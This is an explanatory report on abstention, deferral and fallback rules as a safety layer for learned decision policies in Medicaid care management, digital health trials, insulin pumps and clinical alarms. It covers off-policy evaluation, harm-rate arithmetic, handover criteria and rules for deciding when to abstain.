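# Abstention and fallback rules as a safety layer for learned decision systems in health and social services

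## Learned policies, abstention and fallback rules

Some computer systems in health and social care help decide whom to phone, when to raise an alarm or which service to offer. A learned policy is a rule for such decisions that a program has fitted to past records. Because the policy can go wrong in ways its builders did not foresee, they may add a safety layer, which consists of checks applied before decisions take effect and a plan for cases that fail them. When a case fails a check, the system abstains, meaning that it gives no recommendation, and the decision passes to a fallback, which may be a simple rule written by clinicians, a default setting or a person. Abstention that sends the case to a person is called deferral.

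### A care team and its choices

The US federal government and the states jointly finance and run Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes (KFF, *Medicaid 101*, 2026). The official count, *April 2026 Medicaid & CHIP Enrollment* (2026), put its membership at 66.7 million. Health plans employ community health workers, nurses and social care staff to look after members with complex needs. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) notes that these teams must repeatedly decide whom to contact, through which channel, how intensively, and when to follow up.

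Imagine a team that must choose each day, for each member, between a text message, a phone call, a home visit and a referral to a specialist service. One member has diabetes, went to the emergency department twice last month and has left three texts unanswered. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, describes the team's problem in four terms:

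- The **state** is what the record holds about the member at the moment of decision, such as open tasks, recent hospital use and past contacts.
- The **action** is the text, call, visit or referral.
- The **reward** is a number that scores what followed.
- The **policy** maps states to actions. In symbols, π(a|s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s.

The example follows a real programme. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 people from Waymark, a company that provides such care to Medicaid members. The records distinguish nine actions. Harm means an unplanned event, such as an emergency visit or a hospital admission, soon after a decision. A companion paper from the same team, *Test-Time Learning and Inference-Time Deliberation for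 Efficiency-First Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), sets the reward at 0 when no such event follows and below 0 when one does. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ: V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. The best possible value is therefore zero, which would mean no harm.

An admission that follows a text counts against the text, whether or not a phone call would have prevented it.

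### Judging a policy from old records

Most reinforcement learning in health care works from existing records because nobody would let software learn by trial and error on patients, as Zhao explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026). Messages are a partial exception, since a badly chosen one does little harm and a programme can experiment with them cautiously.

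Records can mislead a program when they omit the reasons staff had for what they did, a problem statisticians call confounding. For example, a nurse visits the members who sound unwell on the phone and may never type in why. Home visits then precede more admissions than texts do, and a program that assumed the visits caused the extra admissions would learn to avoid home visits.

Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how an untried policy would have performed. Its most direct method, importance sampling, gives each recorded decision the weight w = π(a|s)/μ(a|s), the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that past staff took it. Suppose staff visited 2 of every 100 members like the one with diabetes, while the new policy would visit them all. Each of the 2 visited members then gets a weight of 50, and the other 98 get a weight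 of 0. If staff never visited such members, the records can't show how visiting them would have turned out. Over a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. If staff and the policy agree one time in three at each decision, only 1 in 243 records will match the policy on five decisions in a row.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², expresses the loss as a number of patients. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) explains it as the number of evenly weighted observations that would give an equally precise average. When Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated learned policies for drug treatment after a stroke on 44,894 Korean patients, the effective sample size was 0.21% of that number, or about 94 patients. The patients who keep substantial weight may also be unrepresentative. In the intensive-care data of *Evaluating Reinforcement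 Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), they were mostly patients with very short stays. The AI Clinician is a program that learned sepsis treatment from hospital records. Its developers acknowledge in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the method supports little inference in cases where the program and doctors disagree, the only cases in which following it would change treatment.

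A dangerous policy can score well. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so the records of those who died get weights near zero, and the estimate leaves out most of the bad outcomes.

Fitted Q evaluation does not use the weights. It fits a model of future reward for every state and action, then averages the predictions over the actions that the new policy would take. It gives an estimate even for actions with hardly any records. By this method, Rhee's learned policy seemed to beat the physicians (p = 0.0002). When Rhee removed the part of the outcome scores that the patients' condition at admission already predicted, the gain fell to a quarter of its size and was no longer distinguishable from chance (p = 0.291). The Waymark data give another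 reason for caution. In the companion paper, Basu and colleagues estimate a value of zero for their full system, against −0.165 for a policy that imitates past staff. Taken literally, the estimate of zero means that a better choice of texts, calls and visits would prevent every emergency visit and admission that the reward counts. That is very hard to believe, and the estimate seems more likely to be an artefact of the estimator. Basu and colleagues call a prospective study the decisive next step.

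### What a case meets in the safety layer

Designs differ, but a case usually passes through the same parts in roughly the same order.

A model estimates the probability of harm from the state. In the first Waymark paper, this model is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of facts into a probability. Its basic inputs are how far the member's sequence of decisions has run and the reward after the previous decision. Given one case that ended in harm and one that did not, the model assigns the higher risk to the harmful one about 81% of the time. Because this risk depends only on the state, it can be used to stop a case but not to choose between a call and a text. The companion paper estimates a separate risk for each action, so its layer can block some actions and allow others.

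A predicted risk can itself be uncertain. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) trained 1,000 models on randomly resampled versions of one heart-disease dataset and compared the predictions for two patients. The patients' risks looked similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation across the models was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. That is a reason to gather more information on the second patient before deciding. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two sources of unreliable predictions: ambiguous cases, which the model cannot settle from the facts it has, and novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data.

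The layer compares the estimates with a limit. In the first Waymark paper, the limit on predicted risk is 3.77%, so if the member with diabetes has a predicted risk of 6%, the learned policy does not act. That limit comes from conformal calibration, which uses the ranked scores of held-out cases. A builder could also set a limit by weighing the consequences of abstaining against those of a mistake. Some limits need no estimate, such as a member's refusal of consent or a legal cap on how often a programme may phone.

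When a learned system abstains, a fallback rule determines what happens to the member. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes three routes for a system that manages chronic disease. The software carries out low-risk operational steps, such as refill reminders, by itself. Routine medication changes go to a clinician, but the recommended change takes effect if the clinician does not respond within a set time. Riskier or unfamiliar cases wait for a clinician's decision. The design is a company's proposal, and its routing has not yet been tested with real clinicians. The second route deserves suspicion because it gives a clinician's silence the same effect as approval.

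The last part is a log of the state, the estimates, the threshold in force, the recommendation, what staff did and what followed. It should include every override, meaning a person's decision to reject the recommendation. Without the log, nobody can later tell whether the policy, the fallback or the staff made a given decision. Zhao also recommends that programmes monitor the mix of actions, outcomes by subgroup and changes in data quality.

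### Coverage and harm rate

Coverage and harm rate measure the effect of a safety layer. Coverage is the share of cases on which the learned policy is allowed to act. The harm rate is the share of cases, among all cases or any subset, that are followed by the defined bad outcome. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the general form, in which coverage is the probability that the system accepts a case and risk is the average loss over the accepted cases. Statisticians who work with prediction sets instead use "coverage" to mean the probability that the set contains the true answer.

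The table scales the results of the first Waymark paper to 1,000 decisions.

| | Cases | Followed by harm | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | about 18 | 1.82% |
| Kept by the learned policy | 879 | about 10 | 1.15% |
| Handed to the fallback | 121 | about 8 | about 6.7% |

Coverage here is 87.9%. Basu and colleagues report the drop in the harm rate from 1.82% to 1.15% as a relative reduction of 36.8%. The rate dropped because the layer divided past cases into two groups, not because it prevented any harm. All 18 harms remain, 8 of them among the 121 cases that someone else must handle. Whether the total falls depends on what the fallback does for those 121 cases. The 1.15% is also not the harm rate of the learned policy, since these outcomes followed what staff actually did at the time.

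The harm rate among kept cases should also be reported with how many cases were kept, because a builder can almost always lower the rate by keeping fewer. For example, a layer that kept only the ten healthiest members would look very safe.

### How fast a decision can do harm

Zhao argues for demanding more evidence of a system the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. By that standard, decisions in health and social services fall into three kinds.

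Treatment decisions, such as a drug dose or a ventilator setting, can injure a patient within minutes or hours, often irreversibly. Keeping a policy's expected harm low is a poor safeguard, because the policy can still make a rare, severe error. If a forbidden action carries only a large penalty in the reward, the optimisation may find a gain that outweighs it. Zhao therefore wants firm exclusions kept outside the reward. Abstention at least has a natural meaning in treatment, because the doctor continues with usual care.

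Alarms and screening affect patients only through what staff do, or fail to do, in response. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal. One false alarm takes only a few minutes of a nurse's time, but nurses who get a great many learn to ignore the device. Abstention is awkward for an alarm because, if it stays silent when unsure, staff can't tell whether it is uncertain or has found nothing wrong. Kompa and colleagues want the uncertainty displayed, so that a doctor takes a second look or orders another test.

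Outreach and allocation decisions, which the Medicaid team handles, leave the most room for error. Basu and colleagues describe the clinical risk of the outreach channels as low, and a team that sent a text on Monday can phone on Tuesday. Harm builds up more slowly and is harder to see in any one record. A home visit for one member delays a visit to another. If a group gets little service, the records contain little evidence that service helps it, and a policy trained on those records may keep giving it less.

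### Where the idea came from

Machine abstention began with the reading of printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated worn or smudged print as a statistical decision problem and sought the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the two rates. The method also proved useful for handwritten forms. More than twenty-five organisations submitted readings of handwritten digits to a US census conference, with a confidence value for each reading. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, fitted curves to show how error fell as rejection rose. This research provides the reject option, which allows a model to give no answer, but its mathematics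 mostly doesn't cover what happens to the rejected cases.

Control engineers worked on that missing half because they had to use software too complex to verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates their answer with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle. Engineers call this arrangement Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts as a primary controller, a monitor, a backup controller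 and a switch, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the idea to the perception software of autonomous machines.

The 777 rule has a counterpart in care, which is to hand a case over while the fallback can still help. Deferring to a nurse does little good once the member with diabetes is already in an ambulance. The engineers' guarantee does not carry over to care, because it depends on a verified backup and a known region within which that backup works. A clinician's rule for whom to phone first has not been verified and has no such known region, so a team that relies on one has to measure how well it performs.

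## Choosing the fallback

Abstention helps only if the fallback handles the difficult cases better than the learned policy would. The main candidates are a clinician-designed rule, usual care by a person, a conservative default, a stored schedule of earlier decisions, and a random choice with fixed odds.

### The candidates

A clinician-designed rule or score turns a few facts into an action. For example, the outreach team might phone anyone who has visited the emergency department twice in a month and text everyone else. Staff can read such a rule, question it and apply it from a printed sheet. But any evidence for the rule may come from conditions different from those in which it is used. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives an example from drug infusion. A clinical study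 adjusts the infusion rate hourly from a fixed table, and a manufacturer then builds a device that applies the same table more often, which the study did not test. A rule written for a monthly case review has the same problem when software applies it every morning.

Usual care by a person brings in facts that the record omits, such as how the member sounded on the phone. It also has a track record, because the old records describe it. But it takes staff time, and the case waits until somebody picks it up.

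A conservative default is a setting that clinicians choose in advance because it should do little harm to most people. In outreach, it might be the programme's standard monthly call. It needs no data. A conservative default may still need to provide treatment. A person with type 1 diabetes whose pump stops delivering insulin can become dangerously ill within hours, so the FDA's example of a sensible response to a disconnected sensor is for the pump to keep delivering insulin at a predetermined level.

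A stored schedule consists of decisions that the learned policy made while it was still working. It keeps some of the personal tailoring, but it becomes outdated.

The fallback can be a random choice with fixed odds, but only where clinicians would be content with either action. This would be reckless for a drug dose but can be acceptable for a text message. Its advantage is that the team knows the exact probability of each action. If a fair coin makes the choice, μ(a|s) is 0.5 and no weight in an off-policy evaluation can exceed 2, whereas the rarely made home visits in the earlier example had weights of 50. Days on the fallback therefore produce unusually reliable evidence.

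### What a fallback must pass

A fallback has to work when data are missing, since missing data are often the reason it is needed. The phone-or-text rule above fails in this case. If the hospital feed goes down, the software treats everyone as having had no emergency visits and texts every member. The rule needs an explicit instruction for a blank field.

Some systems guess missing values and continue. HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity, did this when step counts arrived late. The system did not log its guesses, and the real counts later overwrote them, so analysts could no longer reconstruct what data the algorithm had acted on (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*).

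The team also has to know the fallback's own harm rate, and to know it for the right people. If c is coverage, h₁ the harm rate among kept cases and h₂ the harm rate among handed-over cases, then

overall harm rate = c·h₁ + (1 − c)·h₂.

With the Waymark figures, this gives 0.879 × 1.15% + 0.121 × 6.7%, or about 1.82%. If a better fallback prevented a fifth of the harm among the handed-over cases, their harm rate would fall from 6.7% to about 5.4%, and the overall rate to about 1.66%, which is one or two fewer harms per 1,000 decisions. A clinician's rule with a harm rate of 2% across the whole membership might do better or worse than this fallback, because the handed-over members are at much higher risk than average.

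Usual care has the advantage that its harm rate on those cases, 6.7%, has already been measured, because staff made the recorded decisions. A newly written rule has no such figure, so the team would have to run a trial or estimate one by off-policy evaluation, despite that method's weaknesses. That is a good reason to start with usual care and replace it only if a new rule is shown to be better.

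Finally, staff must be able to carry out the fallback immediately. The FDA tells manufacturers to consider how long users take to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need, and then to verify that users can perform the expected tasks. A home visit that needs a car and a free nurse on a Friday afternoon would fail that test, while a phone call from a list already on someone's desk would probably pass.

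### Two trials that counted their fallbacks

Oralytics and MiWaves are phone apps that use reinforcement learning to decide twice a day whether to send the user a prompt. Oralytics encouraged toothbrushing among 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days. MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25, each for 30 days. Both algorithms kept learning during their trials. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes what each system did when something broke.

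Separate teams built the Oralytics server and the Oralytics app, so the designers expected communication between the two to fail sometimes. Every morning, therefore, the algorithm drew up a schedule for the next 70 days instead of deciding only about that day. The phone collected the new schedule when the participant opened the app, and kept the old one otherwise. The schedule relied on less information the further ahead it looked:

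- For the two decisions of the current day, the algorithm used its current policy and current facts about the participant.
- For the next 13 days, it used the current policy with two facts filled in. It carried forward the last known brushing average, and it assumed that the participant had not opened the app, since opening it would have brought a fresh schedule.
- For the remaining 56 days, it sent a prompt with probability 0.5.

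If the algorithm could not build a schedule at all, every decision in the replacement schedule had odds of 0.5. If the data for a learning update were missing or malformed, the algorithm stored the data it had but did not use them in the update.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists every fault by date. The table gives the totals.

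| Fault | Fallback | Days | People affected each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server went down | Last schedule stored on the phone | 4 | 23 or 24 |
| The algorithm could not read its own database | New schedule with odds of 0.5 | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 |
| App-use data did not arrive | Data left out of the learning update | 8 | 1 |

The first two rows total 101 of the trial's roughly 5,530 person-days, or just under 2%. The share of decisions that came from an old schedule was probably higher, because the list covers only engineering faults, and participants who left the app closed were also on an old schedule.

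In MiWaves, if the algorithm did not respond, the program that coordinated the app sent a prompt with probability 0.5. If a learning update failed, the algorithm kept using its last policy. Trella and colleagues report that three faults triggered these fallbacks, each when the algorithm had crashed or stopped responding.

In MiWaves, the fallback was liable to fail together with the algorithm it backed up, a weakness that the tests above miss. The coordinating program, which was supposed to toss the coin, ran on the same machine as the algorithm and shared its memory. Ghosh and colleagues write that when memory ran short, both eventually crashed. The team added memory and an automatic warning. The Oralytics schedule did not have this problem because it was stored on the participant's phone. A care team can get the same protection by printing or downloading a call list each morning.

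Other faults triggered no fallback because the software did not detect them. Once, the Oralytics server timed out before all the schedules arrived and sent some participants blank ones. A blank schedule looks the same as a decision to send no prompts. Staff found the problem when they noticed that few participants had prompts scheduled. In MiWaves, the trial team removed some fraudulent participants without passing the change to the algorithm, and people then received prompts meant for someone else. Developers fixed the error within a day.

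Checks on what the system sends can catch some of these errors. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how Oralytics staff looked every day for participants with too many or too few prompts. MiWaves automated the check and raised an alert if anyone received prompts at more than 80% of a week's decisions. Neither trial found such a case. A random fallback needs this kind of limit too, because a fair coin would give a participant at least 12 prompts in 14 weekly decisions about once in 155 weeks.

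Trella and colleagues conclude that the fallbacks were worth the effort, because without them the team would have had to improvise changes to the algorithm during the trial. This is a sound argument about keeping a trial interpretable, but weak evidence about harm. Everyone in both trials received the app, so there was no comparison group, and the published counts do not show whether people brushed less well on fallback days. The stakes were also low, since the worst result of a bad toss was an unwanted or missing nudge.

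### Technical failure and uncertainty

All the faults in the two trials were technical. Uncertainty about a participant never caused either algorithm to abstain. Instead, each algorithm's policy accounted for uncertainty by sending prompts at random, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 that depended on how strongly the evidence favoured a prompt.

A safety layer in health and social services needs fallbacks for both abstentions and crashes, and one fallback will rarely suit both. A crash affects everyone enrolled at once and may also make the data unavailable. Because the people affected are an ordinary mix, a stored schedule or a standard setting may serve them tolerably for a day or two. Sending them all to staff may be impossible, since a team that normally receives 121 of every 1,000 decisions would have to handle all 1,000.

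Uncertain cases can carry a higher risk of harm. The Waymark cases above the risk limit ended in harm more than three times as often as the average case. Their records were intact, so the fallback can and should use those records. Choosing an action at random would be indefensible for these members. A stored schedule is little better, because it contains earlier choices by the same policy whose output the layer has just rejected. These cases should go to a person, or to a clinical rule tested on similar people.

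The log should therefore record why each fallback ran. If cases handed over because the model abstained are pooled with those handed over because the system failed, a week of server trouble will make the first group look healthier than it is, and the team may conclude that its fallback has improved.

### Insulin pumps

Automated insulin pumps are the longest-running precedent for a fallback that people use every day. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and a controller adjusts the insulin. Engineers designed most of these controllers from knowledge of how the body responds to insulin, so few are learned policies in the sense used here. Some adapt to the user. For example, the MiniMed 670G, the first approved pump of its type, collects about three days of glucose and insulin data before it starts automatic control.

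In automatic mode, the 670G adjusts the background dose, called basal insulin, every five minutes. If it cannot rely on its inputs, it switches for a limited time to a "safe basal" rate, a fixed dose meant to be tolerable without sensor readings. If the problem persists, the pump goes into manual mode and delivers the basal rates the user and clinic programmed in advance. The intermediate step gives the user time to fix a simple problem before having to take over from automatic mode.

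In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues (2020) followed 30 children and adolescents in Qatar who moved from injections to a hybrid closed-loop insulin pump. The pumps left automatic mode 8.4 times per person per week in the first two weeks and 4.2 times per week by the third month.

The exits happened in both of the situations that the previous section separated. In the first two weeks, 3.3 exits a week came from a missed sensor calibration, which is a missing-data problem. Another 3.9 a week came from high glucose or from insulin delivery reaching its maximum. In those cases the pump handed over control when the user's glucose was already hard to manage, which is the opposite of the aircraft rule that the backup should take over while it can still handle the situation. Later sensors that need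 no routine calibration remove the largest single cause of exits, but not the other two.

The participants spent a median of 89% of the time in automatic mode. Earlier studies of the same pump, cited by Petrovski and colleagues, found lower medians of 88.0% for adults, 80.6% for children and 75.8% for adolescents, and between five and six exits from automatic mode a week. The Qatar group may have done better because it had ten hours of training and close follow-up, but the study had no control group and lasted only three months.

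For the typical adolescent in those earlier studies, automatic control was off for about a quarter of the time. A fallback intended as a brief emergency measure can become a large part of someone's treatment, either because the system keeps exiting automatic control or because the user tires of it and switches it off, so the fallback has to be good enough for regular use. An outreach programme is likely to rely on its fallback in a similar way if staff find the learned policy's requests for missing data more trouble than its advice is worth.

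### Handing control over and taking it back

The FDA's guidance covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, such as insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It is not binding and does not apply to a programme that sends texts. Its only specific recommendations for machine learning are to describe the model, its training and whether the data represent the intended patients. It is still the most useful checklist available for transferring control between an automated system and its fallback.

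The FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it detected a fault. Its guidance also calls for a fallback mode when changes in the patient prevent the device from delivering treatment as intended. In either case, the device must not get in the way of a user who needs to take over.

Entrance criteria are the facts that a device needs before it starts automatic control. For the outreach team, the learned policy might require a current phone number, a record of consent and hospital data no more than a few days old before it starts.

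The FDA uses "exit criteria" to mean the information that a device gives the user when automatic control ends. A nurse who takes over a drug infusion needs to know why the device stopped, how much drug it has given, how the patient's vital signs have changed and how to fix the fault. A message saying only that the system has abstained would likewise be too little for a care coordinator, who needs to know the reason, the recent contacts and any pending action.

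Users should also get a warning before the handover. The FDA gives the example of a device that has delivered at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target. Good automatic control can also hide a patient's decline. If a device keeps raising the dose to hold blood pressure steady, the blood pressure alarm never sounds, and the rising dose is the only sign of trouble. In outreach, a member may likewise stay out of hospital only because the system keeps adding calls.

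Programmes also need rules for returning control to the automatic system, and they are more likely to forget these. The FDA recommends that before automatic control resumes, the device should ask the user what treatment was given in the meantime, so that limits on the total dose still hold. The outreach team faces the same problem. If staff phoned a member three times while the software was down and nobody entered the calls, the learned policy will treat the member as neglected and trigger another call, which may exceed the legal limit.

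Restarting after a crash poses a different problem. In MiWaves, after a crash in the middle of a daily update, the algorithm restarted with its old parameters and used them until the next day's update succeeded. This was safe because the software marked an update as complete only once it had finished. Without that marker, a system could restart with a partly updated policy and no sign of the error.

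The FDA guidance also warns of skill degradation, in which people lose the ability to make and carry out decisions that automation usually makes. This matters when the fallback is a person, because the harm rate for usual care comes from a period when staff made every decision. If the learned policy handles 88% of cases for two years, the same staff, or their less experienced replacements, may perform worse than the old records suggest. The guidance does not give a measure of this effect. A team could guard against it by leaving a random share of routine cases to staff, which would also keep the estimate of usual care up to date.

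### A switching rule with a proof

In control engineering, a suitable fallback can give the whole system a mathematical guarantee. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) prove such a guarantee for a program that switches between a learned policy and a fallback. The program needs a goal, a set of states the system should reach and stay in, such as a pendulum standing upright. It also needs a critic, a function fitted during training that estimates the total future reward from the present state.

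The program stores a benchmark, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step t it then applies these rules:

1. If the system has reached the goal, the fallback acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate exceeds the benchmark by at least a margin ν, the learned policy acts and the new estimate becomes the benchmark.
3. If the estimate falls short, the learned policy still acts with probability p·λᵗ, where λ is below 1, so this chance shrinks over time.
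4. In all remaining cases the fallback acts.

The proof works because the learned policy can act only a limited number of times. Rule 2 applies only when the critic's estimate rises above its previous best by a set amount, and the estimate has an upper limit. If it starts at −100, cannot exceed 0 and must rise by at least 10 each time, rule 2 can apply at most ten times. Rule 3 also applies a limited number of times, because its probabilities shrink over time. With p = 1 and λ = 0.99, they add up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 steps on average over an unlimited run. The fallback therefore eventually takes control for good. If the fallback alone reaches the goal from every starting state with probability at least 1 − ε, so does the combination.

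The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the fallback. It holds even if the critic is badly wrong, as long as the critic's estimates have an upper limit. A second theorem bounds how long the system takes to reach the goal, but it requires more assumptions, including a known rate at which the fallback approaches the goal.

Malaniya and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials for each setting. In the pendulum task, a well-trained learned policy reached the goal in 77% of trials. The fallback always reached it, with an average reward of −373. A cautious combination of the two also always reached it and improved the average reward to −203. In an underwater vehicle task, the most cautious combination with a weak learned policy still reached the goal every time, as guaranteed, but its reward was −1,148, worse than the −660 for the fallback alone.

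In care settings, the more serious limitation is that the method doesn't detect or prevent violations of safety limits before it reaches the goal. A patient could be admitted several times and the theorem would still hold.

A clinical rule is also very unlikely to meet the main assumption. In outreach, members are never permanently out of danger, since someone whose diabetes has been stable for a year can still fall on the stairs. No rule about whom to phone can bring every member, whatever their starting condition, to a life without admissions and keep them there. Insulin treatment comes closer because it has a measurable target range, but meals, illness and exercise keep pushing glucose out of it. Even under automatic control, the participants in Qatar were within range only about 75% of the time, and a fixed basal rate cannot correct a high reading.

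An outreach team could still use the margin ν, which stops small fluctuations in an estimate from switching control back and forth. The team would have to test the resulting rule on its own members, because the proof would no longer apply.

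## Deciding when to abstain

A team with a fallback needs a rule for when to use it. The classic rule compares the harm from a mistake with the harm from giving no answer. This rule is easy to derive, but it can increase harm because it doesn't account for how well the fallback performs.

### The basic cost rule

Suppose a right decision costs 0, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Kompa and colleagues describe this scheme as one way to build a medical model that can abstain. If the system is right with probability q, acting costs 1 − q on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

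1 − q > c, or equivalently q < 1 − c.

If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c = 0.1 for an abstention, the system should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 90%. Abstaining on 100 cases gives a total penalty of 10. Acting on them gives an expected penalty of 15 if the chance of being right is 85% in each case, and 5 if it is 95%.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows disease, q is the probability of the likelier answer. With c = 0.1, the system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 90%, answers no if it is below 10%, and abstains in between. If c is 0.5 or more, the system never abstains, because the likelier of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%.

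The probability does not have to be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer because both exceed 0.8. Near the limit, small errors can change the decision. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule, known as Chow's rule, is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

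### Adding the fallback to the rule

In the basic rule, c must account for everything that follows an abstention, including the fallback's mistakes. A single value of c can do this only if the fallback is about equally reliable on every case. For example, the learned policy might be right on 70% of a group of cases and the fallback on 60%. With c = 0.1, the basic rule sends the whole group to the fallback, because 70% is below the 90% threshold. Mistakes rise from 30 to 40 per 100 cases, and the team also pays for 100 reviews.

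Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the corrected rule. The system should hand a case over when

expected harm under the policy − expected harm under the fallback ≥ c,

where c is now only the cost of the review. In the group above, the left side is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so even a free review would not justify the handover. The correction also works in the other direction. If the policy is right 95% of the time, the fallback 99%, and a review costs 0.02, the system should hand the case over, although the basic rule with c = 0.1 would have kept it.

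The burden of a review has to be measured in the same units as harm. Suppose a team would spend 50 hours of staff time to prevent one unplanned admission, and a review takes 15 minutes. Each review is then equivalent to 0.25/50, or half a percentage point, of admission risk. It is worthwhile only if the fallback lowers the risk by at least that much.

The risk limit in the first Waymark paper does not account for whether a care coordinator's choice would be safer than the policy's. If the member with diabetes would face the same risk whichever of them chose the next contact, handing the case over uses up a review without reducing that risk.

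*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) found that doctors misjudged about 5.5% of photographs of the retina used to detect eye damage from diabetes, while an algorithm misjudged about 4%. The best division of the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, but its error rate was far above its average on a small set that doctors could take over. Part of the gain came from using the time the algorithm saved to have several doctors read each remaining image, so a programme that cut staff instead would lose that part.

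### Signals of uncertainty

Both rules need probabilities that the system can only estimate, so builders look for signs that an estimate is unreliable.

The simplest sign that a system should abstain is the predicted probability. In a yes-or-no question, a value near 50% means the model cannot settle the case. But the probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of model for death within 30 days of a heart attack to data from 40,830 patients and from a random 500 of them. The model fitted to 500 patients estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. An abstention rule based only on the predicted probability would treat this estimate the same as a 24% with a much narrower interval.

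This kind of instability shows up as disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models like the 1,000 that Kompa and colleagues trained. But the models can also agree on a wrong answer. According to *JUCAL* (2026), when every model is too simple for the problem, the ensemble treats their shared error as randomness in the outcome.

Disagreement may also be a poor guide to error on unfamiliar cases, where a safety layer is most needed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested an ensemble of five models that predict how an environment will change after an action. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 in situations close to the training data, but 0.027 under random behaviour. These were not medical models, and a benchmark that Kompa and colleagues cite found ensembles fairly dependable on unfamiliar data. A team can check its own ensemble by holding out one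 clinic or one year of records and seeing whether disagreement rises where errors do.

Distance from past cases is a more direct test of novelty. Even the textbook prediction interval for a straight-line fit uses it, widening with the squared distance between the new case and the average past case. COMPOSER, a sepsis alarm, uses a check of this general kind. Distance depends on which facts the builder includes, so a member who lost their home last week looks as familiar as before if the record has no field for housing. A case can also resemble thousands of past cases and still be about equally likely to turn out either way.

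For a policy that chooses actions, the number of times each action was used in the past also matters. Zhao warns that a policy may recommend a rare action exactly where the records support it least. Even fifty home visits without an admission are compatible with a true admission risk of almost 6%, by the usual 95% standard. According to *A framework for causal inference* (2020), any estimate of an action's effect is extrapolation where staff never used it on similar patients, and conclusions should be restricted to patients who could have received either treatment. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) points to a softer remedy called pessimism, which lowers a policy's estimated value where the records cover its actions poorly. Having many records of an action does not protect against confounding.

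### Chance and missing knowledge

Uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance in the outcome, or epistemic, meaning it comes from what the model has not learned. Uncertainty about whether a particular member will fall on the stairs next month is mostly aleatoric. If ten models all predict 50%, the uncertainty they express is aleatoric. If five predict 0% and five predict 100%, the average is still 50%, but at least half of the models are wrong, and better evidence could show which.

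Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether more data will remove epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although it is usually assumed that more data will. In Young's example, every training case comes from a group whose outcomes are coin flips. Everyone in a second group has the same outcome, but no record shows which. A single case from the second group would settle this, which a million more from the first could not do. Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can fall to zero while this uncertainty remains just as large.

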